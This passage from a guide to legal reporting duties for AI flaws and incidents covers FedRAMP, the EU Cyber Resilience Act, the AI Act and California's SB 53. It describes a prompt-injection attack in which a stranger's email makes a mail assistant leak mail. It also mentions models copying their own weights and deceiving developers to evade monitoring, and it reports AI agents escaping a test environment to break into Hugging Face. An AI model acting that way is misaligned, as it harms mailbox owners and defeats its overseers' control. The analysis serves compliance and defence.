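For other flaws, the provider must also report past ratings and when it expects to lower the rating again. For an accepted flaw, it must provide an explanation instead of a plan. The list doesn't include who accepted the risk or a date for reviewing the decision, so a provider that wants a proper acceptance record has to add them.

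These facts go into the provider's monthly reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must also list accepted vulnerabilities in a quarterly report. The reports must give agencies enough information to judge the risk without irresponsibly revealing details that would help an attacker. For a prompt injection, the provider could describe what the attack achieves and leave out the wording that works.

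FedRAMP recommends that agencies review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2, unless the provider recommends safeguards or the agency uses the service in a higher-risk system. Agencies generally need to review an accepted flaw only when the provider lists it or when they reassess their own risk. So if a provider reduces a flaw to N2 and then accepts it, agencies may never ask about it.

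### The mail assistant at Class C

Suppose the company now sells its mail assistant as a Class C cloud service, and three agencies use it. The researcher's report arrives on day 0, and the team finishes its evaluation on day 1.

The flaw is internet-reachable because the malicious email comes from outside. It is likely exploitable because a stranger can send the email automatically without logging in. Each email exposes one mailbox, but FedRAMP rates the combined effect on all agencies, and a stranger could email every employee. The attack could therefore expose most of the mail at all three agencies, which makes the flaw N5.

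| Day | What the company does | New rating | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluates the flaw and sends an incident report within an hour | N5 | Lower the rating by day 3 |
| 3 | Limits the assistant to the past week's mail when it handles a message from outside | N4 | Lower the rating by day 7 |
| 7 | Requires an employee to approve every reply to an outsider | N2 | Lower the rating by day 55 |
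| 193 | Has still not fully mitigated or remediated the flaw | N2 | Label it as accepted by this day |

The change on day 3 lowers the rating because a week's mail is not most of an agency's data. But it is still a large amount, and more than one agency is affected, so the company should keep treating the flaw as a reportable incident. On day 7, the rating falls to N2 on the assumption that employees will catch nearly all the bad drafts and only a few messages will leak. The company can then stop treating the flaw as an incident. But if the company finds in its logs that a stranger has already stolen mail, that theft is an incident it must still report, despite the flaw's lower rating.

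The deadlines in the table run from each new rating. This is an assumption, because FedRAMP counts from "evaluation" without specifying which one. If it means the original evaluation, the second and third reductions are due by day 5 and day 49, so a cautious company would work to those dates.

The company might argue that the approval step makes the flaw unlikely to be exploited, which would extend the 48-day deadline to 192 days. That argument would be hard to defend if one malicious email in a hundred still succeeds, because a stranger can easily send hundreds.

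From day 7, the company has two reasonable options. One is to block all sending while the assistant handles a stranger's message, which should bring the rating to N0 if data has no other way out. This remediates the leak and fully mitigates the model's underlying weakness, so neither the leak nor the weakness needs the accepted label.

Or the company can keep the approval step because the agencies want drafted replies. If it decides on day 7 to do nothing more about the flaw, the flaw is an accepted vulnerability from that day, and the company has to explain why in its next report. Waiting until day 193 to classify the flaw as accepted would be appropriate only if the company were still working on a fix.

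Neither option settles the matter permanently. FedRAMP expects providers to look for vulnerabilities again after significant changes. At Class C, it also expects them to check at least every 14 days anything likely to drift from its assessed state, which arguably includes a rented model that its developer updates without notice. The company should also evaluate how each new flaw interacts with those it has only mitigated. For instance, a bug that let the assistant skip the approval step would make the accepted flaw dangerous again.

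### Flaws without a CVE number

CISA can't put a flaw in the KEV catalogue unless it has a CVE identifier, and it publishes no answers about automation or technical impact for flaws without one. The mail assistant's flaw probably has no identifier. An agency that had built the same assistant for itself could work out those answers, but no listing in the catalogue would shorten its deadline, even if attackers were using the flaw every day. A flaw with an identifier might still not be listed, because CISA's original criteria for the catalogue also require a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update, and many prompt injections don't have one.

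FedRAMP defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat security controls, including misconfigurations and weak passwords. A provider must therefore evaluate and report a prompt injection that leaks mail, even if it has no CVE identifier. Without one, only the rule about CISA's due dates doesn't apply. The assistant's rude replies to people with foreign names fall outside the definition because they don't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data.

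An agency that runs its own assistant could have 14 days to patch a catalogued flaw in one of the assistant's software libraries, while the catalogue sets no deadline for fixing a prompt injection that leaks the same mail. The agency could close that gap by applying FedRAMP's tests to its own systems. The original company, which uses the assistant only internally and has no federal customers, could also apply them, although neither the catalogue's rules nor FedRAMP's bind it.

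## When must the flaw itself be reported to an authority?

Most reporting duties begin with an incident, but a few begin with a vulnerability, and the trigger varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, a manufacturer must report a flaw once it learns that an attacker has used it. In China, a company must report a flaw once it knows the flaw exists. In the US, makers of medical devices report flaws according to the risk to patients.

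The EU rule is Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, but most of the Act, including the duty to fix flaws, applies only from 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers practically all IT products that connect to a network (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*). The duty to report falls on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name, even if another company built it.

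### What "actively exploited" means

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. The definition sets no minimum severity, so a manufacturer must report a minor flaw that one attacker has used, but need not report a Critical flaw that nobody has used. FedRAMP, by contrast, expects cloud providers to report the most dangerous flaws before any attack.

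A researcher who tests a product in good faith is not a malicious actor, so the researcher's email about the mail assistant would not trigger the duty.

One past attack is enough to require a report, because the Act's definition covers a flaw that an attacker "has exploited". *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, refers more narrowly to flaws that attackers are "currently" exploiting, but a manufacturer should follow the Act.

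The duty also covers products that were on the market before September 2026, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer does not have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. It must still report an attack it learns of later, even if it already knew about the flaw.

### When the manufacturer "becomes aware"

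The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. In guidance published on 27 July 2026, the European Commission places that moment after an initial assessment, when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its own product. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission wants "becoming aware" read the same way as in EU rules on data breaches and network security.

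A manufacturer may first hear of a possible attack from a customer's complaint or a news story. The reporting deadline doesn't start running while the manufacturer still has to check whether the claim is true, but the manufacturer can't put off checking. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) stressed prompt assessment, particularly where the vulnerability may pose a significant risk.

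A published exploit doesn't by itself trigger the reporting deadline, because it shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said this in a webinar three days before the reporting duty began, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy Schutzwerk. The same reasoning would apply to a working prompt injection posted online.

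Nor does a CVE number for a component. A product may contain thousands of components from other suppliers, and a CVE only identifies a flaw in one of them. Schutzwerk reduces the Commission's guidance to three questions:

1. Does the product contain the vulnerable code?
2. Can an attacker reach that code in the product?
3. Has an attacker actually exploited it there?

The manufacturer must report only if all three answers are yes. A listing in the KEV catalogue therefore isn't decisive either, since the attacks behind it may have hit other companies' products, but it is a good reason to check the logs. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish cybersecurity authority, could be read more strictly, because it tells manufacturers to report an exploited component flaw once they confirm that their product is "affected". A manufacturer based in Ireland might want to ask the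 authority before relying on the third question.

Manufacturers also need their own record of when they became aware. When ENISA's reporting platform opened, its reports of exploited vulnerabilities had no field for that time, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. A dated note of what the team knew, and why that did or didn't amount to reasonable certainty, would be the best evidence in a dispute.

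### The three reports

The manufacturer reports in three stages:

- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware**, it sends an early warning. This says that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability and, where the manufacturer knows, in which EU countries the product is available.
- **Within 72 hours of becoming aware**, it sends a notification with general information about the product, the vulnerability and the exploit. It also describes what it has done, what users can do to protect themselves and how sensitive it considers the information.
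- **Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available**, it sends a final report. This covers the vulnerability's severity and impact, the fix and anything the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

The first two deadlines are outer limits, because the manufacturer must report "without undue delay". The 14 days for the final report start only once a measure exists, and a mitigation is enough even if the vulnerability is still there. If the manufacturer never finds a measure, the final report never falls due, although the authority can ask for interim reports.

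Suppose the company now sells its mail assistant as a program that customers install on their computers.

| Time | Event | Duty under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The researcher reports the flaw | None yet |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | The team finds a strange outgoing message in a customer's log | Assess it promptly |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The team confirms that a stranger's email made the assistant send the message | The company is now aware and must inform affected customers |
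| Wednesday, 15:00 | | Early warning due |
| Friday, 15:00 | | Notification due |
| The next Monday | The company releases a version in which an employee must approve replies to strangers | Final report due within 14 days |

The platform may show a different deadline. If the company sends its early warning at 17:00 on Tuesday, the platform's counter adds 48 hours and shows the notification as due at 17:00 on Thursday, 22 hours before the legal deadline. ENISA says in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated on 15 October 2026, that it will correct this in a later release.

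The company must also tell affected customers, and all customers where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this. It doesn't require the company to publish the details, and the European Commission accepted in its March draft that a manufacturer may share them only with the customers concerned. If the company takes too long, the authority can inform customers itself.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Reporting does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

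### Severe incidents

Article 14 sets separate reporting rules for severe incidents that affect a product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

Read literally, this definition would cover many attacks that exploit a flaw in the product. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, separate the two tracks by where the attack happens. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw in the product that someone has used against users or other people. A severe incident affects the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance. In the recitals' example, an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. Similarly, an attacker could replace an AI model's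 weights with poisoned ones before the manufacturer sends out an update.

The first two deadlines are the same as for vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer must state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. The final report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not a fix exists.

### Who receives the report, and who may not

The manufacturer reports once, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If the manufacturer has no main establishment in the EU, it reports to the CSIRT in the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has no representative, the location of its importer determines the CSIRT, then that of its distributor,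 and finally that of most of its users. Choosing the wrong CSIRT can invalidate the report.

The first CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. It also gives the national authorities that enforce the Act whatever information they need. There are two exceptions.

The CSIRT that first receives the report may delay passing it on to other CSIRTs for as long as strictly necessary. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists the three grounds for delay in a Commission regulation: the nature of the information, doubts about whether a receiving CSIRT can keep it secure, and a platform that is compromised or out of service. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides whether to grant it.

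ENISA itself can receive a reduced version, in what the Act calls "particularly exceptional circumstances". The manufacturer has to state in the 72-hour notification that at least one of these conditions applies:

- As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the vulnerability only in the country of the first CSIRT.
- Sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests.
- Sharing it would create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

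ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has filed a report and cited security grounds, which product is affected, and the general nature of the exploit. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the CSIRT share the rest. Under both exceptions, the manufacturer must still report the flaw to its own CSIRT.

### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act applies to products, so a company's duties depend on how it delivers its AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. Phone apps and browser extensions are covered. A web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product.

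| AI system | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Assistant that customers install on a phone or computer | Yes |
| Coding agent that runs on a programmer's machine | Yes |
| Robot with a network connection | Yes, unless it falls under an exclusion, such as those for medical devices and vehicles |
| Chatbot that people reach only through a browser | No, unless it supports another product's functions |
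| Tool that a company builds for its own staff | No, because the company doesn't supply it to the market |

The original mail assistant, which only the company's own staff use, is in the last row. Article 14 would not apply even if a stranger emptied every mailbox, though other laws might.

An installed assistant usually does most of its processing on remote servers. The Act counts this processing as part of the product if it meets the Act's definition of remote data processing. Under that definition, the processing must happen at a distance, the product must need it to perform at least one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or had someone do so under its responsibility.

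A phone app that sends questions to its developer's own AI model appears to meet all three conditions, so a flaw on the server counts as a flaw in the app. If the developer offered the same chatbot only on a website, it would be outside the Act, but when the website and the app share servers, the Act covers those servers because of the app.

If a company rents its model, the mail assistant's own server code still meets the conditions, even if it runs on another company's computers. This code assembles the prompts and decides when the assistant may send mail. The rented model probably doesn't meet the conditions, because the company neither developed nor commissioned it. Schutzwerk reaches the same conclusion about storage rented from an outside supplier, which it treats as a dependency that the manufacturer has to assess for risk.

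This makes little difference for the reported leak, because the company's own code let the assistant send mail while reading a stranger's message. It matters more when attackers exploit a weakness in the model itself. The company may then doubt that its product "contains" the weakness, and the model's provider may have no product under the Act because it offers the model only as a remote service. A cautious company would report anyway, because it can rarely prove that its own code did not contribute.

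### Does a widely used jailbreak count?

The Act never mentions prompt injection, as the security vendor NeuralTrust notes, but an injection that steals email fits the definition easily because a malicious attacker uses a weakness in the product without the mailbox owner's permission. A jailbreak is harder to classify, and no authority appears to have settled the question.

Jailbreaking arguably counts as exploiting a vulnerability under the Act, which defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The Act takes the term "cyber threat" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where it includes anything that could harm users of a system or other people. Someone who jailbreaks an assistant to get help with malware is a malicious actor and is probably breaking the developer's terms of use.

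But the recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach that results from use of the flaw, and give the example of a weakness in how a product identifies its users. A jailbreak that produces an offensive poem does not breach anyone's security. If a user jailbreaks a model that runs entirely on their own computer, they own the system and have therefore given permission.

The second reading seems stronger for jailbreaks that only produce text, however many people use them. If a jailbreak gets a coding agent to bypass its restrictions and open someone else's files, the manufacturer should treat that as an ordinary security breach. The case is harder when an installed assistant writes malware for an attacker, who then uses it on a third party. The recitals cover breaches that affect people other than the product's users, but this breach results more directly from whatever flaw let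 the malware into the victim's system than from the assistant writing it.

It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. If the model's general tendency to follow instructions in text is a single vulnerability, many manufacturers knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it, and they could argue that they never have to report it. If each route to a harmful result is a separate vulnerability, every new route that an attacker uses starts a new 24-hour reporting deadline. The second approach is closer to the Act's purpose, since authorities can do little with a report that a language model tends to follow instructions in text. But it leaves unclear whether an email reworded to get past an existing filter counts as a new route.

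The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, according to Orrick. In the meantime, a manufacturer that is unsure could report voluntarily, which the Act allows for any vulnerability. ENISA's platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, so the manufacturer would have to contact its CSIRT directly.

### China and US medical devices

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have applied since September 2021. A company that provides a network product, hardware or software, must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering or learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The report identifies the product and version and describes the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach.

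The regulations also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the provider has a fix, and they bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider. If the company sold its mail assistant in China, it would have to report the flaw by Wednesday, two days after the researcher's email, even if the logs contained no sign of an attack.

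The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies vulnerabilities in medical devices by the risk of harm to patients. Under its 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, a vulnerability's risk is controlled if the remaining risk is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if it is unacceptable because existing safeguards are inadequate. The manufacturer assesses this risk by considering both how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt.

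Suppose altered image data can make an AI system overlook a tumour on a scan. If a radiologist reads every scan independently, the manufacturer might reasonably consider the risk controlled. But the risk is probably uncontrolled if the hospital uses the system to decide which scans a radiologist sees.

Fixing a controlled risk counts as a routine update and generally needs no separate report. When a manufacturer corrects an uncontrolled risk, it normally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce this if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

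1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events connected with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, identifies temporary safeguards and makes a plan to remove the risk.
3. Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
4. It belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats, and gives that organisation what it told customers.

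| | What triggers the report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or mitigation | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| China | The provider discovers or learns of the flaw | 2 days | Industry ministry |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer starts correcting an uncontrolled risk | 10 working days, unless it meets the four conditions | FDA |

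The FDA's approach rewards quick repairs, but it relies on the manufacturer's own judgement of the risk. The manufacturer has a reason to choose the rating that requires less reporting, as does a cloud provider choosing between N3 and N4 under FedRAMP. The EU's test leaves less room for this because it depends on whether an attack happened. But a manufacturer that keeps few logs may never find out about an attack, which could easily happen with a model that runs on customers' own machines.

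### A store of unfixed flaws

The main objection to early reporting is that it collects dangerous information in one place. Manufacturers often have to report before a fix exists, so ENISA's platform will hold a current list of exploited flaws in products across Europe. cyberresilienceact.eu warns that a leak would give attackers a list of flaws to choose from.

Governments could also misuse the reports. Microsoft argued in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese state-linked groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws was probably a result of China's reporting rule, then in its first year. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the groups got the flaws from the reports.

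The EU's store of reported flaws should be much smaller than China's because it contains only flaws that somebody has already exploited. Keeping such a flaw secret protects users less, since at least one attacker already knows about it. But a flaw that one group has used quietly against a few targets could do far more damage if hundreds of groups learned about it.

The Act limits how much detail must be reported and who can see it. An early warning need not include technical detail, and the 72-hour notification need only give the "general nature" of the exploit. Until a fix or mitigation exists, the authorities may share information only with those who need it. ENISA adds a flaw to the public European vulnerability database only after a fix or mitigation is available and the manufacturer agrees. ENISA must also secure the platform and report any breach of it to the Commission and the national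 CSIRTs. ENISA says that CSIRTs and selected manufacturers took part in testing before launch.

These limits work less well for prompt injection than for most software flaws. An attacker who learns that a mail assistant obeys instructions in strangers' emails knows almost enough to exploit it, since they only have to write such an email, whereas learning that a program mishandles memory doesn't tell them how to exploit it. A manufacturer reporting a prompt injection flaw should mark it as highly sensitive and, if no mitigation is ready, consider asking its CSIRT to delay sharing it.

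It is too early to tell whether the benefits justify the risk. No figures from the first months of reporting appear to be public, and ENISA's FAQ, updated in mid-October, gives none. The update added an answer for people who had submitted a report by mistake, which suggests some manufacturers are unsure what to report. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028, and it goes to a group of national authorities rather than directly to the public.

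## When must an AI incident be reported under AI laws?

AI laws mostly require a report only after an AI system has caused serious harm, so a flaw that nobody has exploited rarely has to be reported. As of December 2026, these duties apply to few companies, mainly the developers of the most capable models, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Laws that require AI incident reports are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions in July 2025 that required them for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies build products on. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027.

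| Law | Who reports | First report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | Formally applies, but probably has no effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
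| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

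1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change this definition, as the marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

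"Indirectly" matters when a person's decision comes between the system and the harm. Suppose an AI system overlooks a tumour, and a doctor who relies on it sends the patient home. The system has indirectly led to any resulting harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. Harm must still have occurred, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act's "severe incidents" include events that could cause harm but haven't yet.

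The third outcome is the hardest to apply. Privacy and freedom from discrimination are fundamental rights, so a single unfair rejection by a recruitment tool could qualify on a literal reading of the Act. The European Commission's draft guidance would make only significant, large-scale infringements reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), but the Act itself contains no such threshold.

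The second outcome may be narrower than it looks. If an AI system causes a power cut that engineers repair within a day, the disruption is serious, but the provider could argue that it wasn't irreversible.

### Article 73: high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness, marking students' work and helping decide asylum claims. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

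The provider of a high-risk system has to report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits are:

- **2 days** for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states
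- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for any other serious incident.

These time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider could therefore lose part of its 15 days before a customer tells it about the problem, so its contracts should require customers to report incidents promptly. If the provider doesn't have all the facts in time, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

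The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers may want to change prompts and retrain the model straight away, which could break this rule. Keeping a copy of the original system and its logs would help, but it is safest to notify the authorities before making any changes.

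The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. Since the Digital Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

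For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider of the system that overlooked the tumour would instead report the patient's injury under the medical device rules.

#### When does Article 73 apply?

The online copy of *Article 73* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the answer is less clear than that date suggests. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did this by delaying three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026.

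However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the sections that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty therefore probably has no practical effect until those sections apply, though this is an inference from the Act's structure and isn't stated in the text. Even then, systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

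No final version of the Commission's guidance appears to be public. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Comments closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. A later Commission notice, republished in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists the guidance among documents to be developed during 2026.

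### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

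This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, fills this gap:

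| What the model has led to, or is reasonably likely to have led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

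The five-day row goes beyond the Act's four outcomes. Signatories to the Code have agreed to report the theft of a model's weights itself, as well as cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. But the theft itself may not kill anyone, damage infrastructure or harm property in the ordinary sense, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it is reportable only once somebody uses the stolen model to do harm. The deadlines don't apply to a vulnerability in the storage system that nobody has exploited.

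The Commission has published a reporting template for these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

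1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

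A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

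The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, describes the incident, explains why it qualifies and notes whether the model was in internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

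If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's best model, the EU's Code would give the developer five days to report the theft. California would not require a report until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It is the closest any of these laws comes to covering a dangerous flaw in a model's behaviour, but it applies only when the model deceives its developer, so a flaw that lets any stranger manipulate the model wouldn't qualify.

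New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it after the governor signed it in December 2025, and its definitions now closely follow California's. The main difference is its shorter deadline, which gives a large developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

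FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes New York's reporting requirement as more demanding than the EU's. New York's deadline is shorter for most incidents, but the EU allows only two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, and its definition of a reportable incident also includes less extreme harms.

An act of Congress or a court ruling could still displace both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't suspend either law, because a president can't repeal a state statute, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in September 2026. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

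### The mail assistant before anyone is harmed

The company in the running example has received the researcher's report and found no sign of an attack in its logs, so it has nothing to report under any of these laws.

Under the AI Act, the company is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, because it built it and put it into service for its own use. The outside developer is the provider of the model. A tool that summarises and sends mail is not on the high-risk list, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even after an attack. Article 55 and the two state laws bind only developers of very large models, so they don't bind the company, which rents its model.

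The model's provider probably has nothing to report either. The flaw hasn't led to any of the four outcomes, and nobody has breached anyone's security. If attackers later emptied thousands of mailboxes at many companies, the provider would have to consider whether its model had indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. It could argue that each customer had chosen to let an assistant both read messages from strangers and send mail. The word "indirectly" weakens that argument but leaves unclear how much of the cause must lie in the model.

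Suppose the company also starts using the assistant to rank job applications. That use is on the high-risk list, so Article 73 should matter from December 2027, at least if the company puts the feature into service after that date. The email flaw would still not be reportable as long as nobody had used it, even though security teams rate it High. But if the assistant had ranked people with foreign names lower for months, the company might have a serious incident to report, because EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in recruitment. This could be the case even though no attacker was involved and CVSS would score the problem 0.

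### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how uncertain the definitions are even after an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

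OpenAI also notified the AI Office. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is easy to see why for three of SB 53's four categories, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable, and would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and whether a test of hacking skills counts as a test designed to provoke deception. California nevertheless sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, according to the Los Angeles Times.

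#### Did the AI Act require a report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the OpenAI-Hugging Face break-in to be reported, partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

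The disagreement has three parts.

One open question is whether the exemption still covers a test after the agents have escaped it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accident well. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should change the law to cover models that are still in testing.

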